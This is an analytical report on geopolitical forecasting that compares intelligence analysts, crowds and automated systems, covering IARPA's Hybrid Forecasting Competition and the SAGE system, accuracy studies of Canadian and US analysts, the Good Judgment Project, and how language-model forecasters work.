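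A person and a machine together might be harder to fool than either alone if they make different mistakes. An analyst who sees only the machine's summary of the evidence is unlikely to provide that protection.

### Recognising that a situation has no useful precedent

A good analyst is supposed to notice when past cases no longer apply. For example, the record of comparable ceasefires is a poor starting point for a forecast if the government that guaranteed the current one has just fallen and nothing similar happened in the earlier cases. A statistical model may still produce a precise number because its data has no variable for that change.

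The historical record gives little reason to assume that analysts will notice a break with the past. In August 1978 a CIA assessment concluded that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a pre-revolutionary situation, and the Shah fled five months later. In the policy memo *LLMs to Fill the Void*, Bokhari, an undergraduate, lists the Iranian revolution with Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and the September 11 attacks as events that US intelligence failed to foresee, and proposes language models as a remedy. A list of famous failures cannot establish how often analysts fail, since it leaves out the warnings that proved right and the quiet years in which they correctly predicted no upheaval, but it does show that experienced people can miss such breaks. CSIS, which generally favours human experts, concedes that the IC has a mixed record in long-range political and economic forecasting and suggests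 that advanced analysis of open sources could supplement or even replace analysts in that work.

Claims that machines are inherently incapable of this work are weak too. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, says that AI cannot think, and notes that a language model asked whether it can reason will answer that it generates patterns and cannot generate new knowledge. But a model learns to give that answer the same way it learns to give any other, so the answer is poor evidence of what it can do. Pfaff's description of analysts' work is more useful and includes forming hypotheses, settling disputes between interpretations and bringing out dissent, all of which matter when the past is a poor guide. But this only describes the job, and an agency would still need to find out whether its analysts do it better than a machine.

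An agency could test this claim by having analysts mark in advance the questions on which they expect history to mislead a model, then checking whether the model did worse on those than on the rest. The result might change with each new model. SCSP's report said that the AI of 2024 could not discover novel connections, but it predicted that the models of the following three years would solve complex problems and deliver well-reasoned assessments. It therefore advised agencies to plan for those models instead of the ones they had.

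### Choosing the question a policymaker needs answered

An accurate forecast can mislead an official if it is about the wrong event. Suppose two well-calibrated forecasts give a ceasefire a 10 percent chance of formally collapsing by 1 April, and sporadic shelling a 40 percent chance of closing the only road to the relief camps. An official who asked only about the ceasefire might conclude that the outlook was good and send a convoy down that road. An analyst who knew about the convoy would have asked for a forecast about the road as well.

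SCSP describes a core competency of analysts as knowing their audience, what it needs to know and when a change is worth a warning. A reported case from March 2026 suggests how much can depend on this skill. Fitsanakis (2026), in *Classified US intelligence report suggests Iran regime unlikely to fall or change*, relays a Washington Post account of a report by the National Intelligence Council. The council reportedly did not consider a protracted American and Israeli ground war, or a revolt by Kurdish, Azeri or Baloch separatists, either of which could have changed its answer. The report is classified and the account second-hand, so officials may have asked for a narrower assessment, or another document may have covered those scenarios. Still, the analysts apparently left out important possibilities, so the case is no proof that human analysts choose questions well.

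Machines can already do some of this work. SCSP suggested asking a language model for the ten most likely causes of unrest in a country, or having it track what an official will want to know before a summit. A model that went through such a list for Iran might well have raised the possibility of a separatist revolt.

Analysts may be better placed than a machine to choose which question to forecast, because the right question depends on the decision the official has to make. For example, somebody has to learn that a convoy is planned, and the official may not want to type that into a system or may not realise that it matters. An analyst who has worked with the official for a year may find out in conversation. A machine could also ask about the official's plans, so the analyst's advantage depends on what officials are willing to tell each of them. Neither CSIS nor SCSP offers evidence on that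 point.

The analyst also provides some independence. An official who can query a system in private can reword a question until the answer supports a policy he already favours. He might ask about a "full-scale offensive" after getting an unwelcome answer about "renewed fighting". An analyst can object to the new wording, or at least point out that it changes the question. She can also give in to pressure, which is one reason the IC has an ombuds. A system that recorded every version of the question would help, but only if someone other than the official checked the record.

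### Answering the official's next question

An official who reads that a ceasefire will probably hold may want to ask the analyst what would change her mind, whether an offer of security guarantees would make a difference, and how seriously she took a general's remark. A finished report answers the questions its author anticipated. According to The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, it usually leaves out the alternative hypotheses and source biases that the analyst weighed. The official can still ask about them, as long as the analyst remembers them and has not changed jobs.

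The same article proposes using AI to record each step of the analysis in a searchable log for readers. A good log would reduce the need to rely on the analyst's memory. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), published in *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes a more ambitious system in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time and adjust to one another. An official's question could then prompt new collection immediately, without waiting for the next report.

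Participants in SCSP's workshops already disagreed about how much of this conversation to automate. Technologists expected officials to search finished intelligence themselves. People with experience of analysis worried that a model would invent things, and insisted that its answers meet the same standards as a human's. In 2026 a contributor to The Cipher Brief imagined an ambassador spending the half hour before a meeting questioning an AI system about the threats he faced and testing his assumptions. The contributor says that parts of such a system exist, and cites OSIRIS, a CIA system that summarises open-source material and answers questions about it through a chatbot.

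If such systems become reliable, officials will have less need of an analyst to retrieve facts or explain routine reasoning. CSIS predicted that explaining the implications of intelligence to US policymakers would remain a uniquely human strength, but it gave no evidence for this, and a capable model can list the implications of a broken ceasefire. The stronger argument for human analysts is that they can speak for their agency. Finished intelligence represents the view of an agency, or of the whole IC, because colleagues have argued over it and managers have approved it, while an answer that a machine composes in ten seconds has had no such review. An analyst or briefer can tell the official which parts the agency stands behind, where another agency disagrees, and what she still needs to check. In GovCIO Media's *CIA’s Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*, Lakshmi Raman, the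 CIA's chief AI officer, asked who takes on the risk and makes the decisions once AI has sped up the processing, a related question that greater accuracy would not answer.

Even the role of speaking for an agency doesn't require a human, since the agency could in principle give a machine that authority. It would have to decide in advance which commitments the machine could make on its behalf, and officials would have to accept them. There is also little evidence about how well analysts perform this role now. CSIS and SCSP both stress contact with policymakers, but neither measures whether officials understand a forecast better or make wiser decisions after talking to an analyst.

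An analyst can speak for the agency without approving every forecast beforehand. She could discuss a nightly list of 400 machine forecasts with officials, as long as she knew the region and understood how the system had reached its numbers. Many analysts may not be ready to do this. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, says that most receive little training in what AI tools' outputs represent or how to evaluate them.

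## How hybrid forecasting systems were built around human forecasters

The most extensive public experiment in combining people and machines for intelligence forecasting is IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which the agency announced in August 2017 and ended in May 2020. Its organisers decided in advance that people would contribute to the forecasts, which shaped whom the research teams recruited, what software they built and which comparisons they could make. The results are therefore better evidence on how to add machines to a group of human forecasters than on whether the humans were needed.

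### A human role written into the rules

IARPA had already studied forecasting by crowds and by machines separately. Its Aggregative Contingent Estimation programme (ACE), which began in 2011, collected probabilities from many people to find better ways of combining them. The Good Judgment Project was its most successful team. Another programme, Open Source Indicators, forecast unrest in individual cities from more than 30,000 data feeds. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC)* (2016), the notice that invited bids, explained that the agency wanted to combine the two approaches because people have biases and can answer only so many questions, while statistical models can answer many more but often do badly on new or unusual issues.

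Goldstein (2016), the programme's manager, told prospective bidders in *HFC Proposers' Day* that "the analyst will always be in the loop in the IC [intelligence community]", and concluded that every method had to use human forecasters or their forecasts. His slides excluded machine-only models, purely human crowds and simple averages of the two. Within those limits, teams could send some types of question to people and others to a model, combine both on the same question, or let automated traders compete with people in a prediction market.

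Goldstein's premise was about how agencies work. He did not claim to have shown that people improved machine forecasts, and the evidence in his slides could not have shown it. In one chess event, people using computers had won 53 of 95 games against chess engines, but if the two sides were evenly matched, the people would do at least that well about one time in seven. A more impressive study of US presidential elections found that averaging polls, economic models and expert predictions cut the error by about 40 percent compared with a typical component, but the best component may have done nearly as well as the combined forecast.

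A machine-only method therefore could not compete in the main programme. Goldstein warned that the formal solicitation would supersede his slides, but the solicitation also asked for systems with both human and machine components. The organisers' official baseline for each team was a human crowd whose forecasts they combined with ACE's methods. Teams could submit a model's forecasts separately, and researchers later used these to score some of the models alone.

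Machines could compete in a parallel contest with $200,000 in prizes. According to IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge*, entrants worked on largely the same questions and received a stream of human forecasts, which they could ignore. Entrants earned points by getting a lower Brier score than the human crowd, and the organisers used the crowd's forecast for each question until an entrant submitted one.

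The main programme also allowed teams to fix bugs in their models but barred them from choosing data or tuning a model by hand for a particular question. This made it easier to see what an automated system could do by itself, but it also excluded some of the help experts might be best placed to give, such as warning that a government had changed how it counted deaths.

### Who took part and how they were scored

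IARPA gave contracts to three teams, led by HRL Laboratories, Raytheon BBN and the University of Southern California (USC). Much of the engineering in HRL's proposal concerned the people. HRL Laboratories' *HRL Researchers Receive IARPA Award for Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (2017) describes a system named MATRICS, for Machine-aided Analytic Triage with Intelligent Crowd Sourcing, with incentives to keep its human forecasters working and stop them from leaving. IARPA's page about the finished programme does not list HRL among the main contractors, and most of the detailed public results come from the USC team.

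The forecasters were members of the public. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches Hybrid Forecasting Competition* reported that the independent testers, led by the non-profit MITRE, would draw on thousands of volunteers. When too few stayed active, the programme added paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. None of these people needed a security clearance or had to explain a forecast to an official, so their scores are weak evidence about the skills the previous section described.

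Questions had between two and five possible answers, and forecasters divided 100 percent probability among them. The organisers used the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2 and averaged it over every day a question was open, so a forecaster who was wrong for two months and right on the last day scored badly. When the answers had an order, such as price ranges, the scoring penalised near misses less than larger errors.

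Goldstein planned for 350 to 500 questions a year, more than three times as many as in ACE. He chose a large number so that teams would have to ration human effort and leave more work to machines.

### How SAGE turned a question into a machine forecast

The USC team's system was called SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events). *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes how it worked in 2019. One question asked for the price of petrol in Nairobi that November. SAGE compared the wording with known templates, identified the product, place and date, and retrieved the price history from the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, whose data would settle the question. It did this without human help and kept updating the price history while the question was open.

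SAGE then ran several statistical models on the series. The simplest was a random walk, which uses the latest value as its forecast for the next one. Exponential smoothing averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. SAGE relied most on ARIMA, which predicts the next value from earlier values and the model's recent forecasting errors. The software chose ARIMA's settings automatically.

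These models forecast a quantity, so SAGE had to convert the result into probabilities for the possible answers. *SAGE* (Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a question about whether the Nikkei share index would be below 20,550, above 21,750, or in between. As an illustration, if a model predicted 20,900 with a bell-shaped error whose standard deviation was 500, the lower boundary would be 0.7 standard deviations below the prediction and the upper one 1.7 above it. After rounding, the probabilities would be 24 percent for the lowest range, 71 percent for the middle and 4 percent for the highest.

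Only about 45 percent of the questions in 2019 had an obvious series of this kind. For some of the others, such as those about elections and leaders' resignations, the team built special models or used the answers to similar past questions, but these methods covered few questions or performed poorly. SAGE could also match a question to a standard code for political events and show the user a grid of coloured squares representing how often such events had occurred. The question about whether a ceasefire will hold would probably have been handled this way, and a person would have had to work out what the squares meant for that particular ceasefire.

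Of the 28 models the team tried, the best was a simple average of ARIMA and exponential smoothing, which clearly beat a recurrent neural network. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the simpler model's advantage partly to the competition, since new data sources sometimes arrived with only a few hours' notice and the team had few resolved questions for testing models. Bad data caused more problems than the choice of model. Some sources revised their historical figures, and errors in converting event records into monthly counts could be hard to find without rebuilding the series by hand.

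### What the forecasters saw

Each question page in SAGE showed the question's wording, the rule for settling it, sliders for the probabilities, a box for reasons and other users' comments. In 2019, the team randomly assigned SAGE's 547 users to three versions of this page. The first showed historical charts where these existed, the second added ARIMA's forecast, and the third let users switch models, change the period of data and adjust the forecast. The team included the third version because earlier research had found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, but hardly anyone used the extra controls.

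Users could ignore the model's forecasts. The designers wanted the model to discourage wild guesses without making everyone give the same answer, because a crowd's average is more accurate than its members' individual forecasts only if they make different mistakes. They also wrote a half-hour cartoon course on probability and how far to trust a model. Users who took it made better forecasts afterwards than users who read general articles about forecasting instead.

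A separate program decided which questions to show each person first. It used the person's record on similar questions and moved questions that already had plenty of answers lower in the ranking. After about two months, users who received these recommendations had Brier scores around 7 percent lower than users who saw a standard ranking. This improvement, which came from managing people's time, was as large as most of the gains the team measured from the forecasting models.

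### Combining three people and a model

SAGE kept the most recent 40 percent of the human forecasts on a question and gave older ones among them less weight. It gave more weight to people with good records, to those who updated often in small steps, and to those who wrote longer explanations with more sources and numbers. Huang, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020), in *Anchor Attention for Hybrid Crowd Forecasts Aggregation*, express the core of this approach as a formula. For a yes-or-no question, the weighted average is

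average = Σ(*d* × *w*^γ × *p*) ÷ Σ(*d* × *w*^γ)

where *p* is a forecast, *d* shrinks as the forecast ages, and *w* measures the forecaster's past accuracy. Huang and colleagues set *w* to one divided by the forecaster's average Brier score. The exponent γ controls how strongly accuracy counts: with γ = 1, someone whose average score is half as large gets twice the weight, and with γ = 2, four times the weight.

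The second step corrects the average for over- or underconfidence:

log-odds of final forecast = α × log-odds of average

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). Multiplying them by α moves the forecast away from 50 percent if α is greater than 1 and towards 50 percent if α is less than 1. Individuals tend to be overconfident, but the average of a crowd is often too cautious, because each member may know only part of the evidence. If several people have separate reasons to think a ceasefire will hold, those reasons together justify more confidence than any one person has.

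SAGE combined model forecasts with human ones. In its best version, a model's forecast had the weight of eight average forecasters on questions with a time series and four on other questions. The table applies this weighting to the ceasefire. All the numbers in the table are illustrative, and the skill weights are relative to an average forecaster.

| Forecast | Probability that the ceasefire holds | Recency (*d*) | Skill (*w*^γ) | Total weight |
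| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person with a strong record, today | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Person with an average record, last week | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Person with a weak record, today | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model, today | 0.6 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The weighted forecasts add up to 1.6 + 0.35 + 0.45 + 2.4 = 4.8 and the weights add up to 7, so the weighted average is about 0.69. The final forecast would be 0.72 with α = 1.2 and 0.65 with α = 0.8. SAGE's best version moved forecasts towards the middle at the start of the 2019 season and slightly away from it by the end.

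The three people alone would have averaged 0.80, so the model made a large difference here. If fifty average forecasters had said 0.8 that day, the model would have lowered the average only to 0.79. The designers also had to prepare for questions that nobody answered, where the model's forecast would be the only one available. So although IARPA excluded machine-only methods, a hybrid method could still produce a forecast that no person had contributed to.

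### The 2018 trial

The first trial ran from March to September 2018. In *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, Beger and Ward (2018) compared volunteers, Mechanical Turk workers and the automated ARIMA system they had built for the USC team. They analysed 48,931 forecasts on 156 questions. The average Brier score was 0.32 for volunteers, 0.39 for the ARIMA system and 0.43 for Mechanical Turk workers.

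Those averages are unfair to the paid workers, because people answered every kind of question while the machine answered only the 49 for which it had suitable data. On those questions the picture changes:

| Forecaster | Saw no chart | Saw a chart | Saw a chart and the machine's forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteers | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Paid workers | 0.39 | No such group | 0.38 |

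The machine's 0.39 therefore matched the paid workers' result and was much worse than the volunteers'. Accuracy depended more on who the people were than on whether they had a machine's help. A system's designers could have concluded that people beat the machine or that people added nothing, depending on which group they had recruited.

The volunteers who saw the machine's forecast did worst of the three volunteer groups, but this is not good evidence that the forecast made them less accurate. The volunteers who saw only a chart also did better than the others on questions that had no chart, so they may have been better forecasters to begin with. Using a statistical model that adjusted for question difficulty, Beger and Ward found that a chart helped slightly and a machine forecast hurt slightly. Charts, machine forecasts and the type of forecaster together explained only about 1 percent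 of the variation in scores. Bugs had also given some users stale data or bad forecasts.

The software did better than people on a few subjects, including killings by Boko Haram and data breaches. In those cases, someone had to turn a list of separate events into monthly counts to see any trend, and the software did that automatically. People consistently did better on oil production, food prices and financial indicators, where the figures were already easy to find.

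### The 2019 trial

The second trial was larger and cleaner. It ran from April to November 2019, with 398 questions and 1,085 paid workers. SAGE had 547 of the workers. The testers put the other 538 on a separate platform without charts or machine forecasts, and combined their answers to form the human-only baseline.

SAGE's best official method had an average Brier score of 0.3065, against 0.3398 for the best human-only method, a reduction of about 10 percent. IARPA gives the same figure for the programme as a whole. The difference was 0.126 of a standard deviation, which is conventionally considered a small effect.

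Little of that gain came from adding machine forecasts to the final average. Benjamin and colleagues took the difference of 0.0333 apart by rerunning the season with one change at a time:

| Change | Share of the gain reached |
| --- | --- |
| Combine the baseline crowd's forecasts with SAGE's weighting rule | About 31% |
| Add the forecasts of SAGE's own users | About 97% |
| Add the machine forecasts to the average | 100% |

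Some of SAGE's users had seen machine forecasts, so part of the machines' influence came through those users. But the best SAGE method also used forecasts from both crowds, while the baseline used only its own, so SAGE drew on about twice as many people. The trial shows that the hybrid system as a whole beat the baseline, but not how much of the benefit came from the machines and how much from the extra people.

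The last step also contributed little partly because of how the model was weighted. The two crowds made about 153,000 forecasts, an average of 384 per question. Even after SAGE discarded the older 60 percent, a model that counted as eight people would usually have had only a small share of the total weight. Giving the model more weight might have produced better or worse results.

Machine forecasts appeared to help somewhat more on questions for which the team's strongest model had a forecast. On these questions, the average forecasts of groups who could see machine forecasts had Brier scores 6 percent lower than those of groups who could not. Adding the model's forecast to the average afterwards improved accuracy by another 2 to 3 percent. None of these effects was statistically significant by itself.

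The benefit also depended on the user. Across all users, those who saw ARIMA's forecast did about as well as those who saw only charts, and slightly worse than the baseline crowd. Among the top quarter of forecasters, however, those who saw the model did better than the baseline crowd on questions with charts, scoring −0.618 against −0.545 on a difficulty-adjusted scale where lower is better. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that people need some expertise to know when to use a model. But the ARIMA group's scores were also more spread out than any other group's, so some of its apparent advantage at the top may reflect greater variation rather than better use of the model.

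On 153 questions, two of the time-series models, used alone, beat the average person but fell slightly short of the best combination of forecasts from people who had not seen machine forecasts. A few very bad forecasts, some caused by faulty data, accounted for part of the shortfall. The best model and the crowd tended to do badly on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores. This is the strongest reason in these results to combine them, because each can reduce the effect of the other's worst mistakes.

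Huang and colleagues tested the combination more directly. They trained a neural network to learn how much weight to give each forecaster on each question. It scored 0.297 with human forecasts alone, 0.318 with machine forecasts alone, and 0.290 with both (lower is better). When they removed the labels that identified each forecaster, the combination scored 0.303, no better than human forecasts alone, so the machine forecasts helped only when the network could distinguish them from human ones. The test was retrospective, and the network could learn how good a forecaster was from questions that closed after the one it was predicting, which a live system cannot do.

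### Constraints that came with the crowd

Recruiting and keeping people took up much of the programme's effort. In 2018 there were too few active volunteers, and the organisers put the paid workers who replaced them into only two of the three groups, which spoiled that year's experiment. In 2019 the programme paid $20 a week for at least five forecasts, or at most $4 each. SAGE's own users made about 184 forecasts per question, so a typical question may have cost several hundred dollars in wages. The payment rules emphasised keeping workers over rewarding accuracy, and Benjamin and colleagues think different incentives would probably have changed the forecasts' quality.

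Each person could also cover only a fraction of the questions. SAGE's users averaged 134 forecasts over the season, many of them updates. An average user who never updated a forecast would still have covered only about a third of the 398 questions. A statistical model can produce a daily forecast for every question it can process, at almost no extra cost.

The machine models were most useful when each question had few human forecasts. The team simulated a larger set of questions by deleting some users at random, which left fewer human forecasts per question. Accuracy fell, but it fell less when the average included a model. In another simulation, the team repeatedly removed the worst forecasters and limited the number of forecasts on popular questions. The Brier score improved from 0.397 to 0.375 with only 38 percent of the original forecasts. An agency that insists on human forecasts could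 apparently use far fewer of them if it can identify its better forecasters.

People's forecasts also go out of date. A user who gave a ceasefire an 80 percent chance on Monday might not return until the following week, even if fighting broke out on Tuesday. SAGE discarded and discounted old forecasts mainly for this reason. Discounting reduces the influence of an old forecast but cannot supply the forecast the user would have made after hearing the news.

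The need to show people a forecast favoured models they could understand on a chart. This probably reduced accuracy only slightly in 2019, because simple models did best anyway and the team could use a different, more complicated model in the final average. It could matter more if a better model's forecasts were hard to explain. The designers would then have to choose between showing users a weaker forecast and asking them to trust one they could not check.

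The hardest constraint was that SAGE could not find a suitable data series for machine forecasts on more than half of the questions, so people had to do most of the work on those. The team also could not reliably predict whether people or a model would do better on a given question. By the end of the season, a program could identify some bad machine forecasts in advance, but only modestly better than chance. Goldstein's idea of sending each question to whichever forecaster suited it was therefore not yet possible when the trial ended.

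SAGE depended on people for unusual questions because of the software available in 2019. It used an early language model, BERT, to judge which questions were similar when matching questions with users. Language models that read the news and forecast events directly came later, so the competition's results do not show how much people would add to current systems, particularly on the questions that SAGE could not parse.

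### REASON and the analyst's argument

SAGE collected people's probabilities and combined them by a fixed rule. The software in IARPA's later REASON programme (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) is instead supposed to comment on an analyst's draft, pointing out relevant evidence she has missed and weaknesses in her reasoning. She can accept or ignore the comments, and she still makes the judgement herself.

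SAGE would have produced a probability for the ceasefire, such as 0.72. A system like REASON might prompt the analyst to check whether her two reports about the general came from the same dinner, or to consider a collapse of the government that guaranteed the truce. This approach is closer to how agencies already work, and it fits Directive 203's requirements for good sourcing and alternative explanations. It also doesn't need a large crowd, but it doesn't increase the number of questions an analyst can answer.

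SAGE and REASON need different tests. Researchers could score SAGE's forecasts as soon as the outcomes were known, but to test REASON, they have to judge whether the software's comments led to better evidence and arguments. A well-argued report may still give the wrong probability, so to find out whether the comments also improve forecasts, an agency would have to record the analyst's probability before and after she read them and compare both with the probability from a machine working alone.

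## How accurate analysts, crowds and machines are

Analysts are hard to compare with machines because few scores of analysts' accuracy exist. Most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). The public evidence on analysts comes mainly from one Canadian unit and from a prediction market that the US intelligence community ran on its classified network. Automated forecasters have many more public scores, but almost all are for questions that anyone can research in open sources.

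### Canadian forecasts with numbers attached

The strongest results for professional analysts come from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from reports that a strategic intelligence unit produced between March 2005 and December 2011. The unit expressed its judgements in numbers as well as words. One forecast, for example, gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Subject experts then established what had happened.

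The average Brier score was 0.074, which Mandel and Barnes split into three parts:

0.240 (uncertainty) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.016 (calibration error) = 0.074

The first number is the score a forecaster would get by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events in the set that occurred. The second is how much the analysts improved on that score by distinguishing events that happened from those that did not. The third is how much imperfect calibration worsened their score. By this measure, the analysts removed about three-quarters of the uncertainty. Of their forecasts, 94 percent were on the right side of 50 percent. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling which events would happen.

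The result holds when unclear cases are included. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, and giving partial scores to those forecasts raised the average only to 0.090. Treating vague forecasts, such as those that said an event "could" happen, as 50 percent forecasts raised it to 0.097.

The analysts were, if anything, too cautious. Their probabilities were too close to 50 percent, especially on harder questions and those that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes corrected this by multiplying the log-odds of each forecast by a constant, as SAGE did for its crowds. The best constant was 2.2, which turns 75 percent into 92 percent. It cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. They chose the constant using the same forecasts it corrected, so it would probably help less on new ones. An agency could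 still try this at almost no cost.

In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) questioned how much these scores show. The two psychologists led the Good Judgment Project, and Tetlock had earlier found that political experts were poor forecasters. They pointed out that 96 percent of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year, whereas many of those in Tetlock's study covered five years or more. Over half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which is possible only if the analyst was nearly certain and right. The experts classified 55 percent of the questions as "harder" after the outcomes were known, and Tetlock and Mellers asked what those questions were being compared with.

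Mandel and Barnes addressed part of this objection in a larger study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018). They extracted 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them, this time by translating words such as "likely" into numbers. The forecasts were again very accurate, and the reports' most authoritative judgements were just as accurate. This is evidence against the idea that easy topics had inflated the average. But authoritative judgements can still be easy, and nobody outside the unit answered the same questions for comparison.

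The Canadian results show that analysts working under normal conditions, presumably with access to classified reports, can be accurate over periods of up to a year. Because of the missing comparison, the results do not show how much the classified reports helped. Tetlock and Mellers say that the best teams of public forecasters in their project got similar Brier scores over similar periods, though on different questions.

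### American reports against a classified market

*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes the intelligence community's prediction market, which started in 2010. Participants traded shares in events, using points instead of money. A share paid 1 point if the event happened, so a price of 0.60 meant a forecast of 60 percent. Over its life the market received about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, all with access to the classified network.

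*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared finished intelligence with a prediction market. Stastny and Lehner took 99 forecasts from 41 highly regarded reports, published between October 2012 and May 2014, and posted them on the market as questions. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market's forecasts were off by an average of 30 percentage points, compared with 42 for the reports.

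Access to later news does not seem to explain the market's lead over the reports. The market's questions went up weeks or months after the reports came out, but its lead was largest on the questions posted soonest. When the readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for later events, the average error fell only to 39 points.

A more serious problem is whether five readers can recover what a report meant. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, reanalysed the data and found that readers' interpretations were strongly related to their own opinions, which they had recorded just before opening the report. He also calculated Brier scores for each kind of forecast:

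| Forecast | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Classified prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' interpretation of the report | 0.252 |
| The same, adjusted for later news | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading the report | 0.150 |

Analysts working alone therefore did about as well as the market. They may have done better than the market after reading the report, but that difference was not statistically significant. Mandel concluded that the study could not show whether the market beat traditional analysis.

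He is right that the study is a poor measure of what the reports' writers believed, but it is a better measure of what a policymaker would take from the reports. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, the readers' interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more, and an official reading the same page would have had the same difficulty. Mandel and Irwin found a similar problem in the Canadian data, where accuracy fell when readers had to decide for themselves what the likelihood words meant.

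The analysts, or the readers interpreting their reports, also overestimated how often events would happen. Only about 18 of the 99 events occurred. A forecaster who gave every event an 18 percent chance would have had a Brier score of about 0.15, far better than the readers' interpretations scored, though nobody knew that rate in advance. Readers apparently took an analyst's warning that violence might spread as a prediction that it would.

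The reports were still useful. In 37 cases a reader moved her own forecast away from a report's conclusion after reading it, and in 32 of those her forecast improved. Stastny and Lehner infer that the reports' explanations contained information that the analysts who wrote them had not used well in their own forecasts.

These results suggest that how an agency collects and expresses its analysts' judgements can matter a great deal, but the IC made little use of that finding. One official interviewed by Samotin and colleagues estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited the market, and its funding ended in 2020. The results don't show how much access to secrets improves accuracy, because the authors, the readers and the market's participants all had clearances.

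### The Good Judgment Project and the 30 percent claim

Writers have often misreported a comparison between people with and without security clearances. The popular version is that "superforecasters", the top 2 percent of participants in the Good Judgment Project each year, beat intelligence analysts with secret information by 30 percent. The figure goes back to a Washington Post column of November 2013.

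The underlying study, led by Seth Goldstein of IARPA, compared the classified market with the project's volunteers on 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The project's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate than the market. But Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at the company that grew out of the project, acknowledge that this method pooled forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters. They say no data exist on whether any individual superforecaster did better than any individual analyst.

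Much of the gap came from how the project combined its forecasts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review of the study for the research consultancy Arb, reports that the project's own prediction market did about as well as the classified one, and that a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. The winning method gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the result away from 50 percent. Goldstein's team picked it from many methods after seeing the results, which would normally be suspicious, but several of the project's other methods came within 2 percent of it.

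The volunteers could therefore be less accurate than the cleared analysts, equally accurate or more accurate, depending on the rule used to combine the volunteers' forecasts. If an agency had applied the rule that put the volunteers ahead to its own analysts' forecasts, it might have closed the gap or overtaken the volunteers.

The study is still the best public evidence that secret information adds less to forecasts than one might expect, at least on questions that IARPA could also put to the public. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* gives examples from the tournament, such as the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea and the gap between Spanish and German bond yields, both of which newspapers cover. A question about whether a government is hiding a weapons programme depends much more on secrets, and it may never have an answer that a public tournament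 could score.

It is also unclear how much analysts in the classified market knew about the subjects they were forecasting. A former participant in such research pointed out, in reply to the Arb review, that analysts chose their own questions, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing at the price of the rouble.

### How a language model makes a forecast

SAGE could make its own forecast only when it had a suitable data series, but a language model can attempt nearly any question because it can read the news. Most of the best systems combine a commercial model with a program that guides it through the research.

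Suppose the question is whether a ceasefire will hold until 1 April. The program gives the model the wording of the question and the rule for settling it. The model breaks the problem into parts, such as how long similar ceasefires have lasted and whether either side is moving troops, and searches for information on each, often by starting several copies of itself. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three copies of itself and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7 percent with its reasons.

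A single answer is unreliable, because the same model may find different articles or weigh them differently the next time. Systems therefore repeat the process. Five attempts at the ceasefire question might give 0.62, 0.70, 0.55, 0.71 and 0.67, which average 0.65. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which another copy of the model instead acts as a supervisor and reconciles the disagreements. If the attempt that gave 0.55 had relied on an outdated report of shelling, the supervisor could discount it.

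The last step is calibration, a statistical correction that can reduce language models' systematic biases. If past forecasts were too cautious, the system might multiply the log-odds by 1.3, which would raise a forecast of 0.65 to 0.69. The method is fully automated because nobody has to see the forecast before it goes out.

Companies are trying to improve each step of machine forecasting. According to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, some combine models from different developers and have them debate the answer. Mantic, a British startup, buys data that public models can't access. Its rival Preseen is trying to score pundits' track records to decide which pundits to use.

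### The standings in late 2026

*ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, found that the best language models did clearly worse than superforecasters. In November 2025, Alur and colleagues reported that Bridgewater's system had matched superforecasters on that benchmark. The system did worse than the market consensus on a harder set of questions from actively traded prediction markets.

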